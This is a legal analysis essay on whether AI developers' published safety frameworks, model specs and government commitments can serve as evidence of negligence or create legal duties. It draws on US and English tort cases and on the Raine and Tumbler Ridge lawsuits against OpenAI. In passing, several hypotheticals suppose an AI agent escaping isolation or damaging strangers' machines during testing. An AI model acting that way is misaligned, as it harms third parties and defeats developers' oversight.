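In most American states, a plaintiff can show the jury a developer's own safety policy, and the jury may treat a violation of it as evidence of negligence. Neither violating the policy nor following it is conclusive, because the policy doesn't define reasonable care. New York courts, however, don't let a plaintiff rely on an internal rule that is stricter than the law.

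These principles come from cases about a wet floor, a dark theatre and a dump truck. The cases involved what lawyers call internal rules, meaning a company's own instructions or policies, whether stricter or looser than the law requires. A safety framework is public, unlike most internal rules, but a court would probably treat it in much the same way when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care.

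### A puddle in the garden centre

Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana. The store's manual required employees to react quickly to spills, never leave one unattended, and cordon off the area until the floor was clear. Both sides agreed to let the jury see the manual. The judge told the jurors that violations of the manual tended to show "the degree of care recognized by Wal-Mart as ordinary care". The jury assessed Wright's damages at $600,000 and reduced them by 30 per cent for her carelessness.

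In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury instruction about Wal-Mart's manual was wrong in two ways. First, it assumed that Wal-Mart wrote the manual to describe ordinary care, but a store may require spills to be mopped up quickly to look clean or protect its stock. Second, even if Wal-Mart believed that ordinary care required everything in the manual, its belief was irrelevant because the standard is objective.

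Boehm might have excused the mistake if the manual had been a small part of the trial, but Wright's lawyer had built much of the case on it. During jury selection, the lawyer asked a potential juror how she would feel if she broke the rules in her own employer's handbook, and she said she would feel that she hadn't done what she was supposed to do. Most jurors have worked under similar rules, so they may find "the company broke its own rule" a more natural argument than a comparison of costs and risks. The wording of the judge's instructions therefore matters. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, a judge following *Wright* could let jurors read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but could not tell them that it showed what OpenAI regarded as reasonable care.

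Courts elsewhere mostly agree, although their wording differs. Boehm cited a Colorado decision that a brokerage firm's rules were relevant but did not determine the standard of care. It also cited a Florida decision that a jury should hear about such rules only with a warning that they are "merely evidentiary". In *Steinberg v. Lomenick* (1988), a Florida court accepted that a defendant's rules for its employees are relevant evidence, but held that a plaintiff has no right to a special jury instruction about their violation. The court also cited federal and Illinois decisions that allow plaintiffs to use internal rules to "establish" the standard of care, which sounds stronger than treating the rules as relevant evidence. Marshall Dennehey, a law firm that defends companies, lists several more Florida rulings, including one involving K-Mart in which the court said that the community, not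 a corporation's policy, sets the standard.

### New York's stricter rule

Estelle Gilson had an aisle seat at New York's Metropolitan Opera in December 2001. Donald Taitt, who had Parkinson's disease and walked unsteadily, returned from intermission with his wife after the lights had gone down, and no usher helped them. Gilson stepped into the aisle to let them pass. Taitt lost his balance and fell onto her, and she fell down four steps into the balcony railing. Under the opera house's written guidelines, staff were supposed to escort ticket holders with flashlights when the lights were low.

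In *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005), the New York Court of Appeals ruled six to one against the plaintiff. The majority held that the opera house had no duty to escort Taitt, a patron, and that its guidelines could not be a basis for liability because they went beyond ordinary care. Judge G.B. Smith dissented, arguing that a jury should decide whether the staff had acted reasonably and that the guidelines showed the opera house knew a flashlight was important.

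In *Pomahac v TrizecHahn 1065 Ave. of Ams., LLC*, a 2009 case about floor mats in bad weather, a New York court said that breaking an internal policy may be some evidence of negligence, unless the policy demands more than reasonable care. USLAW, a network of defence law firms, describes a similar ruling in *Branham v. Loews Orpheum Cinemas* (2006). A woman who tripped over a child in the aisle tried to rely on the cinema's policy of checking the aisles every 15 to 20 minutes. The court said that judges must exclude a rule that requires more than the common law does.

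This approach is difficult to apply because the judge has to determine what reasonable care requires, normally a question for the jury, before deciding whether a rule exceeds it. The approach was easy to apply in *Gilson* because the court had already decided that the opera house had no duty to provide an escort. It would be much harder to apply in a case about AI agents, where the standard of reasonable care is largely unsettled.

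Industry custom could help a plaintiff. The leading American developers all test new models for hacking ability, so a developer would struggle to persuade a judge that a clause in its own policy requiring such tests goes beyond reasonable care. It would have a better chance of making that argument about a clause requiring controlled trials of how much a model helps criminals, since the Future of Life Institute found no company that had run such a trial on its flagship model.

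There is also an exception for plaintiffs who knew about the rule and relied on it. The New York Appellate Division left that possibility open in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera*, a ruling the higher court upheld. The exception raises the separate question of whether a promise can create a duty.

### A truck without its alarm

A Massachusetts court gave more weight to a company's violation of its own policy. The safety manual of the Angelo Todesca Corporation, a trucking and paving company, required all its vehicles to have alarms that sound automatically in reverse. In about November 2000, one of its drivers, Brian Gauthier, noticed that his dump truck's alarm was missing. The company's mechanics had no replacement in stock. Gauthier kept driving the truck and noted the missing alarm in his safety report every day.

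On 1 December, Gauthier was delivering asphalt to a road-widening project where a police officer was directing traffic. He told the officer that he would be the next to reverse, turned off his radios, opened his window, checked his mirrors and backed up at two or three miles an hour. The officer walked into his blind spot. Other drivers sounded their horns and shouted, but neither man reacted in time, and the truck ran over the officer, who died later that day.

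Prosecutors charged the company with motor vehicle homicide. The crime required only ordinary negligence, which the court judged by the same standard as in a tort claim. Unlike a plaintiff suing for damages, however, the prosecutors had to prove negligence beyond reasonable doubt. The jury convicted the company and the judge fined it $2,500. An appeal court overturned the conviction, reasoning that Gauthier had taken all reasonable precautions.

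In *Commonwealth vs. Angelo Todesca Corporation* (2006), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court restored the company's conviction by four votes to three. No statute required the truck's back-up alarm, but Justice Spina held for the majority that when an employee breaks an employer's rule meant to protect other people's safety, the violation is evidence of negligence, for which the employer may be liable. He cited section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts and its comment f, which deals with a defendant's departure from its own standards. The sentence he quoted was about departing from the custom of others, and he gave the company's own policy the same effect.

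The jury could therefore find from the breach of company policy that Gauthier had driven negligently, but the breach didn't prove that reversing without an alarm is always negligent. Spina also mentioned other mistakes the jury might have found, such as not sounding the horn. The company's practice also helped the prosecutors prove causation, because the officer might have expected any reversing truck to beep and so might not have realised that this one was moving.

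Justice Cordy, dissenting, objected that the majority had looked only at the words of the policy. The alarms often broke, drivers reported them, and nobody at the trial had ever heard of the company taking a truck off the road for lack of one. Cordy thought Gauthier had followed the rule as the company actually applied it. That is a fair defence of the driver but seems a poor one for the company, which had decided that every truck needed an alarm and then let trucks work without them. If an AI developer's framework required a monitoring system and its engineers routinely launched models while the system was out of order, evidence of this would probably make a civil jury angrier.

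Massachusetts courts still rely on the decision. In June 2026, the court in *Commonwealth vs. Luis A. Carvalho* cited it in a case about a truck driven under highway bridges with its dump body raised.

An internal rule is weaker evidence of what is reasonable than an industry custom, because it records only one company's judgement. But it can be better evidence of what the defendant knew. Angelo Todesca could not say that it had never thought about people standing behind its trucks, or that fitting alarms was impossible. A developer that has published a capability threshold for hacking would likewise struggle to claim that it did not foresee a model being used to hack.

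### Five questions about a clause

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any clause in a safety framework:

- Is it specific enough for a jury to tell whether the developer kept it?
- Does it address the risk that caused the harm?
- Does it demand more than the law requires?
- Was that version in force at the time?
- Did the developer break it?

Suppose a developer's framework has one firm clause and one vague one. The firm clause says, "A model with High hacking ability must have automatic account suspension in place before release." The vague clause says, "We aim to apply safeguards appropriate to each model's risks." On 1 March the developer releases a model with High hacking ability. Account suspension works in the developer's chat app, but not on the interface that programmers use to connect the model to their own software. In April a criminal uses that interface to attack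 a clinic's network and ruins two scanners, and the clinic sues the developer for negligence.

The firm clause names the safeguard, the models that need it and the deadline, so the clinic's expert can easily explain what was missing. The vague clause gives the expert almost nothing to point to, because "aim to" describes an intention and "appropriate" leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. A jury can't easily tell whether the developer fell short of it.

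Both clauses seem to cover what happened to the clinic, though the developer could argue that it wrote the firm one to prevent a severe harm, such as an attack on a power grid, not damage to two scanners. The clinic would reply that the same safeguard prevents both. The parties in *Wright* also disagreed about what a rule covered. Some witnesses said Wal-Mart's manual applied only inside the store, while a former general manager said staff should use it as a guide outdoors too. Scope is the vague clause's strongest point, since it covers every risk.

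Whether the firm clause requires more than the law does depends on what the safeguard costs. If extending account suspension to the programmers' interface would cost $1 million a year and prevent $5 million of expected damage, reasonable care probably requires it anyway, and the clause mainly proves that the developer knew about the precaution. If it would cost $10 million instead, the developer has promised more than the law requires. A New York judge should then exclude the clause, while an Indiana jury could still hear it, along with the developer's reasons for setting itself a higher standard. The vague clause can hardly exceed the law, because reasonable care already means more or less "appropriate" safeguards.

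The date matters because developers revise their frameworks. If this developer changed "must have" to "will consider" in February, it did not violate its framework by releasing the model in March. The clinic could still use the January version to show that the developer knew of the safeguard and thought it practical, and could ask why it changed its mind. The developer would have a good answer if it had found a better safeguard, but not if it was only trying to meet a launch date.

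Finally, the developer could deny that it broke the firm clause. Account suspension was "in place" in the app, and the clause doesn't require it to cover every way of reaching the model. Such disputes can be hard to settle, as OpenAI and the Midas Project have found over GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework might also let executives approve exceptions, in which case the clinic would need to find out whether anyone had approved this one and why. To prove a breach of the vague clause, the clinic would have to show something close to indifference, such as proof that nobody had thought about the programmers' interface before the launch.

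Even if the clinic won all five points on the firm clause, it would still have to prove causation. Suspending the account would not have saved the scanners if the criminal could have opened another one.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the rules that changed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence, among other claims. They rely partly on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A central question in the case is which version of the Model Spec was in force.

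TIME quotes OpenAI guidelines from July 2022 that told ChatGPT to refuse questions about self-harm with a reply such as "I can't answer that". According to the *First Amended Complaint* that Edelson PC filed for the family in October 2025, OpenAI then weakened this rule twice. On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI told ChatGPT to give users who discussed suicide "a space" to "feel heard and understood", and not to change or quit the conversation. It also told ChatGPT not to encourage self-harm, and the complaint calls the two instructions contradictory. On 12 February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

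Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, when OpenAI had already dropped the refusal rule, so his parents can't argue that ChatGPT broke it. They argue instead that OpenAI had a safer rule, used it for nearly two years, and dropped it to keep people talking. The old rule is stronger evidence of feasibility than a rival's practice would be, because OpenAI had run the same product under it. The usual ban on using later repairs to prove negligence doesn't apply, since the stricter rule came before the death.

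The change wasn't necessarily negligent. OpenAI could argue that a flat refusal may leave someone in crisis feeling rejected, and that a sympathetic reply is more likely to get them to accept help. A jury would need expert evidence on which approach is safer, and on whether OpenAI had looked into this before changing the rule. The complaint also cites the timing of a rise in Adam's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, and in the proportion of his messages about self-harm. But his worsening condition could also explain the increase, so timing alone can't prove that the February change caused it.

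The family's lawyers now allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which TIME reports could increase the damages. A changed rule supports the claim of intent because a company rewrites its instructions deliberately, although it may have a good reason for doing so.

OpenAI's public answer deals mainly with causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes a court filing in which the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI said that the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. No court appears to have ruled yet on what the changes to the Model Spec prove.

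### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

A second group of lawsuits concerns OpenAI's rule about when its staff should alert the police. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for gun violence in June 2025. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, and she opened another.

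Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that seven families sued in April and that people who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police. The September plaintiffs also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations had played any part in the decision and said that the investigators report to him.

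OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canadian officials two weeks after the shooting. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* reports OpenAI's position that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which its threshold for a police referral required. The plaintiffs can argue either that the conversations met the threshold and OpenAI broke its own rule, or that the threshold was too high for a reasonable company to adopt.

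The word "imminent" makes the first argument harder. The attack came about eight months after OpenAI flagged the account, so the company can argue that no attack was imminent in June 2025. The same gap helps the plaintiffs with their second argument, because a rule under which reviewers don't report credible plans until the last moment may leave the police too little time to act. For either argument, the plaintiffs need the version of the rule in force in June 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI said publicly that it notifies police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but that was after the shooting and doesn't prove what reviewers had to do before it. OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, but the plaintiffs probably can't use that change to prove earlier negligence.

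OpenAI's main legal argument would make its reporting threshold irrelevant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes OpenAI's argument that it had no legal duty to alert the police, because it is not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a readily identifiable person. If the judge agrees, the negligence claims over the failure to report will end before a jury considers whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The argument also fits New York's approach, though the cases are not in New York. Under that approach, if the law required no report, any reporting policy went further than the law, and breaking it could not count as negligence.

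The company also defends ChatGPT's behavior, saying that the chatbot refused more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. According to EconoTimes, the company also says that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or any plaintiff, which supports its argument that there was no identifiable person to warn.

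The courts have so far ruled only on side issues, not on duty or negligence. In September, OpenAI asked to move the lawsuits to British Columbia, where it says most of the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the quoted ChatGPT conversations sealed, but allowed redactions of weapons instructions and the names of living people. Her ruling will let the public compare what Van Rootselaar wrote with the threshold OpenAI says it applied. A hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss is due on 11 February 2027.

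### Does keeping your own policy help the defence?

In its letter, OpenAI in effect claims that it followed its own rule. In *Wright*, Boehm said that the objective standard "swings both ways", so a defendant's belief that it acted reasonably is no defence if its conduct fell short of that standard. If the custom of an entire trade can't excuse a defendant, one company's policy certainly can't.

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 flagged accounts a year, and five of those users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict threshold, the company would refer 20 accounts to the police, including one of the five. Under a looser threshold, it would refer 200, including four of the five. If the company applies the strict threshold perfectly, it shows only that its staff followed its policy. The jury still has to decide whether a chance to stop three more attacks justified 180 more referrals, nearly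 all of people who would never have hurt anyone. The policy can't settle that question, but the company's reasons for choosing the strict threshold might help the jury decide.

Following the policy does help the defence in other ways. If OpenAI's records show that reviewers applied a written threshold the same way they did in other cases, it is harder to believe the claim that executives intervened to protect the company's image. This evidence is especially useful against an allegation of recklessness or intentional misconduct, because a company that wrote a rule in good faith and followed it was at least trying to be careful.

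The weight the jury gives such evidence should depend on where the rule came from. A threshold is some evidence of careful thought if the developer set it with outside experts, explained it in writing and reviewed it after near misses, but not if the developer wrote it to suit its launch schedule. A developer whose rule matches its rivals' practice can offer that practice as evidence too.

A lax policy that everyone followed may even hurt the company, because the plaintiff can blame the managers who wrote it. If an employee had instead broken a good rule, the defence could at least describe the accident as one person's lapse.

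## Can a public safety commitment create a new legal duty?

A public safety commitment can create a legal duty, but usually only if someone relied on it and the failure to keep it caused physical harm. The families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting may need such a duty, because OpenAI argues that it had no legal obligation to alert the police.

In American law, people generally have no duty to protect strangers. In *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, for example, a Kansas court held that a business had no duty to warn customers about severe weather on their way home or to shelter them from it. A duty can arise, however, from a voluntary undertaking, which is a service or precaution that someone takes on without having to and must then perform with reasonable care. If an ice-cream shop announced that it would sound an alarm whenever a tornado approached, and customers stayed at their tables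 because they heard nothing, the shop might have to pay damages for carelessly failing to sound it.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

Many American courts take the doctrine from the Restatement (Second) of Torts of 1965. Section 323 covers a defendant's duty to the person it serves, and section 324A covers its duty to third parties. California, where several frontier developers are based, follows section 324A. Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* lists what a plaintiff there must prove:

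- The defendant undertook to provide a service to someone, whether for payment or for free.
- It should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect third parties.
- It failed to use reasonable care in providing the service.
- That failure caused physical harm.
- The carelessness increased the risk of harm, or the defendant had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the plaintiff, or the harm happened because someone relied on the service.

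Section 323 is the same except that it leaves out taking over another's duty.

Sections 42 and 43 of the Restatement (Third) update these rules. Under section 43, the defendant only has to know, or have reason to know, that its service will reduce the risk of physical harm to a third person. Bittakis (2014), in *Duty Under Negligent Breach of Contract Claims*, explains that the defendant need not have intended to protect the plaintiff, as long as the plaintiff belongs to a class of people whom the service makes safer. This would help a plaintiff suing an AI developer, because safety testing protects large groups of people whom the developer could not identify individually.

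A defendant that has begun to provide a service has undertaken it, even without an explicit promise. In *Bjerke v. Johnson*, a Minnesota court found no decision under section 323 or 324A that required such a promise. Courts are less certain about a defendant that makes a promise and then does nothing. The Second Restatement takes no position. An Indiana appeal court held in *Light v. NIPSCO Industries, Inc* that a promise may support a claim even if nothing was given in return, and the Third Restatement's commentary accepts any promise to reduce a risk of physical harm. Schwartz and Appel (2011), in *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties Under the Third Restatement*, object that a utility could become liable for missing a safety deadline it had set for itself. They write from the defence side, but their reading of the Restatement seems right. An AI developer that announced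 a monitoring system for June and was still building it in September could be liable in the same way.

The condition about increased risk depends on the court's comparison. Suppose ten users of a chatbot would attack someone in a given year if nobody monitored their accounts. Careful monitoring would stop six of them, but the developer monitors carelessly and stops only three. The seven remaining attacks are three more than under careful monitoring and three fewer than under none. Section 43 requires the carelessness to raise the risk beyond what "existed without the undertaking", so the comparison is with no monitoring and the victims can't meet the condition. Section 324A doesn't specify the comparison, which gives plaintiffs more room to argue, though many courts read it the same way.

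### A lighthouse without a light

In October 1951, the tug *Navajo* ran aground on Chandeleur Island, in the Gulf of Mexico, where the Coast Guard's lighthouse was dark. Seawater damaged a barge-load of fertiliser. The tug's owner and others sued the US government, alleging that the Coast Guard had failed to inspect the light properly, repair it or warn ships. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), Justice Frankfurter wrote for a 5–4 majority of the U.S. Supreme Court that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there. But once it did, and sailors came to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working and, if the light went out, to notice and either repair it or warn ships.

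The tug's owner still lost at trial, in *Indian Towing Company v. United States* (1959). Judge Christenberry found that the Coast Guard had inspected the light about three weeks before the accident, on its normal schedule. The switch that failed was a type expected to last 20 to 60 years, and the Coast Guard broadcast a warning as soon as it discovered the fault. Christenberry blamed the tug's master, who had not fixed his position for more than two and a half hours and kept going although he was lost. The light appeared in official lists as "unwatched," with a warning that such lights might go out, so the master should not have relied on it completely. Christenberry also cited *The T.J. Hooper*, because the *Navajo* had sailed with a broken depth-sounder.

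An AI developer would be in the Coast Guard's position if it offered to warn businesses whenever it saw hackers using its model against them. Some businesses might then stop paying for their own alerts. The developer would have to run the service carefully or tell them it had stopped. It would not have to guarantee a warning of every attack. If it had said publicly that the system missed some attacks, a business that dropped all its other defences would have a weaker case.

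### A duty no wider than the promise

A company that takes on one precaution does not become responsible for every related one. Carlisle, a manufacturer, installed paint pumps at an army depot in Pennsylvania and agreed to train the staff to use them. Its employee's lesson lasted between half an hour and two hours and did not cover fire safety. Two months later, a static spark ignited paint-thinner vapour, and the fire killed two workers and badly burned a third. Judge Bibas held in the Third Circuit's *Byers v. Finishing Systems, Inc* (2026) that Carlisle had no duty to give full safety training. He wrote that a promised service creates duties, but "no more than what is promised".

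Bibas also found that the workers met none of the further conditions in section 324A. Carlisle had not made a fire more likely or taken over the depot's duty to teach its staff to handle thinner safely, and no one could rely on a lesson about pumps as general safety training. He compared the case to a landlord promising one security guard, which doesn't entitle tenants to rely on the protection of two. The workers argued that Carlisle knew more than the depot about the dangers of its pumps, but Bibas answered that the duty depends on what a company undertook, not on what it knew. People suing AI developers will often want to make the workers' argument. Under *Byers*, however, a developer that promised to test a model for help with biological weapons has not promised to test it for hacking, even if it knows a lot about hacking.

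A court may find that what looks like a plain promise is not an undertaking. Wal-Mart's code for its foreign suppliers set basic labour standards and said that the company "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", to enforce them. Workers in five countries alleged that suppliers often broke the code with Wal-Mart's knowledge, and that only 8 per cent of audits in 2004 were unannounced. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (2009), Judge Gould of the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that Wal-Mart had only reserved a right to inspect, rather than promised to do so. The sentence appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the contract set out consequences for suppliers that broke the code but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect.

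That is a generous reading of the word "will". AI developers will want to cite it, because their frameworks also seldom provide any consequence for the developer for breaking a commitment. A plaintiff could reply that Wal-Mart's code mostly told other companies what to do. A developer's framework covers its own conduct, so the developer can't easily describe a promise to monitor its models as a right reserved against someone else.

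### Promises that protect only against physical harm

Farmers suing the seed company Syngenta lost an undertaking argument because their losses were purely financial. Syngenta had sold American farmers a genetically modified corn that China had not yet approved. The corn spread through the country's supply, China refused the shipments, and prices fell. Farmers who had never used the seed argued that Syngenta had voluntarily undertaken to follow a trade association's policy on launching new modified crops. In *In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litigation* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas rejected this argument because Kansas courts apply section 324A only to physical harm. The farmers also said that Syngenta had put their property at risk of physical harm, but this failed because they were not claiming for any such harm. Hugging Face would have the same difficulty if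 its losses were purely financial, whatever OpenAI had promised about containing its agents.

A plaintiff with a purely financial loss may have a stronger claim if the defendant supplied information for that plaintiff's use. Bittakis describes *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), in which a seller of beans hired a firm to weigh them. The firm knew that the buyer would pay according to its figure, but it got the weight wrong and the buyer overpaid. New York's highest court allowed the buyer to sue the firm. A bank that bought an AI agent because the developer had sent it a carelessly prepared safety certificate could cite *Glanzer*. Someone who had only found the developer's framework on its website would have a much weaker argument.

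The Kansas farmers won without the undertaking argument. In June 2017, a jury awarded them almost $218 million on their ordinary negligence claim. Associated Press' *Syngenta settles US farmer lawsuits in China corn trade case* (2017) reported that Syngenta settled the farmers' lawsuits that September.

### Trade bodies and parent companies

A plaintiff may be able to sue over safety standards he has never heard of if the company that harmed him relied on them. William Snyder caught HIV from a blood transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984. Blood banks could not yet routinely test for the virus, but they could have used surrogate tests for signs of other infections common among people at risk of AIDS. The American Association of Blood Banks had not recommended these tests. A jury found the Association negligent and 30 per cent responsible, and the New Jersey Supreme Court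 upheld the verdict in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996).

According to LexPlug's *William v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks*, the Association inspected and accredited nearly every blood bank in the country and invited them and the public to rely on its standards. It had not collected or supplied the blood Snyder received, but the blood bank that supplied Snyder's hospital used those standards as its main guide. The court based the duty on broad considerations of foreseeability and fairness, not on section 324A alone, so courts in other states may be slow to follow it.

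In AI, *Snyder* is more relevant to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum than to a developer. If the Forum recommended a weak method for isolating agents and its members adopted it, someone harmed by an escaped agent could argue that the Forum had invited the industry's reliance. But the Forum doesn't accredit its members, so it has much less influence over them than the Association had over blood banks. Schwartz and Appel worry that such liability would discourage trade associations even from campaigns to keep tyres properly inflated. That fear is reasonable for a body that only gives advice, but less persuasive for one that accredits companies, because those companies' customers may stop checking for themselves.

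In England, a parent company's published policies may help create a duty to people whom its subsidiary harms. Villagers in Zambia sued Vedanta, a British company, over pollution from a copper mine run by its subsidiary. Freshfields' *Lungowe v Vedanta sustainability policies and the duty of care* notes that much of the villagers' evidence of Vedanta's control came from the company's own publications, which claimed responsibility for environmental standards throughout the group. Cambridge University Press' *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (2019) quotes Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court, who wrote that a parent may incur responsibility to third parties if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries, "even if it does not in fact do so".

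The court found only that the villagers had an arguable case that Vedanta owed them a duty, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing risk in multinationals* says. Mayer Brown (2019) wrongly described the judgment as holding that Vedanta owed the duty. The court was deciding whether the claim could go ahead in England, and the parties settled in 2021 without a trial. That year, in *Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell*, the same court let Nigerian communities pursue Shell's parent company over oil spills. It rejected a lower court's suggestion that issuing group-wide policies could never by itself create a duty, but again decided only that the claim was arguable.

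Both cases concern a parent and its subsidiary, so a court might not apply them to a developer and its customers. If it did, they would help a bystander, because Lord Briggs did not say that victims must have read the parent's claims. American plaintiffs, by contrast, usually have to show that somebody relied on the promise.

### What developers promised governments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have employees and outsiders test new models for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then available. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

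The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 go further. The companies agreed to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text also calls these commitments voluntary, and allows a company to change its approach if it explains why in public. The signatories "undertake" to develop and deploy their models responsibly, but that word alone is unlikely to persuade a court that they took on a legal duty, since it also appeared in Wal-Mart's code.

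Neither document is a statute, and an injured member of the public could hardly enforce either as a contract. To use them in a negligence claim, the plaintiff would first have to identify a service in them. Testing a model before release might qualify, although the developer would say that it was only checking its own product. The Seoul promise not to deploy a dangerous model is harder to describe as a service, because it is a promise not to act. Typical safety frameworks include better candidates, such as monitoring use of a model and suspending dangerous accounts, because a developer does these things continuously and partly to protect outsiders.

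The plaintiff would then have to meet one of the further conditions. A developer rarely takes over another's duty by making these promises, since nobody else had a legal duty to test its models or watch its users. Increased risk is also hard to show, because a skipped test normally leaves the public no worse off than if nobody had promised one. A plaintiff could argue that under a typical framework the developer may release a model only with certain safeguards, so without the promise there would have been no release. The developer could reply that it would have released the model anyway, as companies without frameworks do. Most plaintiffs would therefore have to prove reliance.

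### Three fires

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it monitors its models day and night, and suspends within an hour any account that uses them to break into computers. To save money, it switches the monitoring off for a month. That month, a criminal spends two days using one of the models to break into internet-connected boilers, which overheat and start fires in a house, a hotel and a shop. The homeowner uses the developer's chatbot and has read the promise, the hotel is one of the developer's business customers, and the shopkeeper has never heard of the developer.

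To establish reliance, the homeowner has to show that the promise led her to do something that exposed her to the attack. She has a good argument if she had planned to take her boiler offline and the promise changed her mind. Choosing this chatbot over a rival's wouldn't be enough, because the criminal could have attacked her boiler whichever one she used. Few people could prove that a company's safety statement changed what they did. In the Syngenta litigation, lawyers questioned more than 100 farmers about a letter the company had sent to all its seed buyers. Only one had seen it, and none said it had led them to buy the seed.

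The hotel could have better evidence, such as an email cancelling its $40,000-a-year security service after the developer's sales team sent it the framework. But its contract may limit what it can recover. According to Schwartz and Appel, the Third Restatement's notes advise courts to be sceptical of unnegotiated disclaimers. A large hotel, however, may well have negotiated its terms.

A guest injured in the fire has signed no such contract with the developer and can use the hotel's reliance in her own claim. If the developer had expressly agreed to manage the hotel's computer security, she could also argue that it had taken over part of the hotel's duty to keep guests safe. A general promise in a framework wouldn't be enough for that. Bibas contrasted Carlisle with a contractor that owed a duty to workers on a highway project because it had explicitly agreed to monitor their safety.

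The shopkeeper did not rely on the developer's promise to monitor users, and the risk to his shop was no higher than if the developer had never made it. He would need to find someone else who relied on the promise, such as a boiler manufacturer that left out a security feature because it trusted the developer's monitoring. Reliance by "another" counts under section 43, which would cover the manufacturer. Section 324A is worded more narrowly and mentions only reliance by the person who receives the service or the injured third party.

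If the developer had signed the White House commitments, the shopkeeper might also claim that the government had relied on them and held back from regulating. The companies did present the commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived. But he would have to prove that the government would otherwise have passed rules in time and that those rules would have prevented the fire, which a court would probably consider speculation.

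### When the developer already has a duty

The shopkeeper might not need the promise to establish a duty. Under section 7 of the Third Restatement, which Stapleton (2009) examines, courts would presume that the developer owed him reasonable care if it created a risk of physical harm by offering a model that could hack boilers while its monitoring was off. This presumption would apply whether or not anyone relied on the developer's framework. The framework would then be evidence of breach, as the Wal-Mart manual was in *Wright*. The same analysis applies when a developer's own agents damage a stranger's machines during a test.

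A promise matters more when the complaint is that a developer failed to protect someone from a criminal. The New Hampshire opinion in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)* states the competing rule that private persons have no general duty to protect others from criminals. In the boiler case, the developer would argue that the criminal created the danger and that it merely failed to stop him, and the shopkeeper would answer that the developer supplied the tool. Kierans and colleagues propose that AI companies remain responsible for such misuse, as nuclear operators are for harm that outsiders cause when a plant's security is inadequate. That would remove much of the need for a promise, but the nuclear industry has its own liability regime, which a court can't simply apply to AI.

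In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the families could argue that OpenAI undertook to protect the public when it scanned conversations for violence, had staff review them and set a threshold for calling the police. That looks more like a protective service than anything in the White House commitments. But if a court followed *Byers*, OpenAI would have undertaken only to report threats that met its threshold. The families would also have to show that its failure to report left people in more danger than if it had never looked at the account. They might argue that banning the account led the shooter to use a new one that reviewers were not watching, but they would need evidence that this made an attack more likely.

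Reliance would be no easier to prove, because neither the victims nor the Canadian police seem to have given up any precaution because they expected OpenAI to warn them. A future case could be different now that OpenAI has said publicly that it notifies the police of imminent and credible threats. If a school reported a worrying student, and officers closed the file partly because they had heard nothing from OpenAI, a later victim could argue that the police had relied on the company's promise.

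## Can a broken safety promise be punished as deception?

A court can punish a company for a broken safety promise if the promise was specific enough to be false. A government that sues usually doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, that anyone relied on the promise, or that anyone was harmed. But most of the money goes to the state or to customers, so a bystander such as Hugging Face may get nothing from a successful case.

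### Who can sue and what they can win

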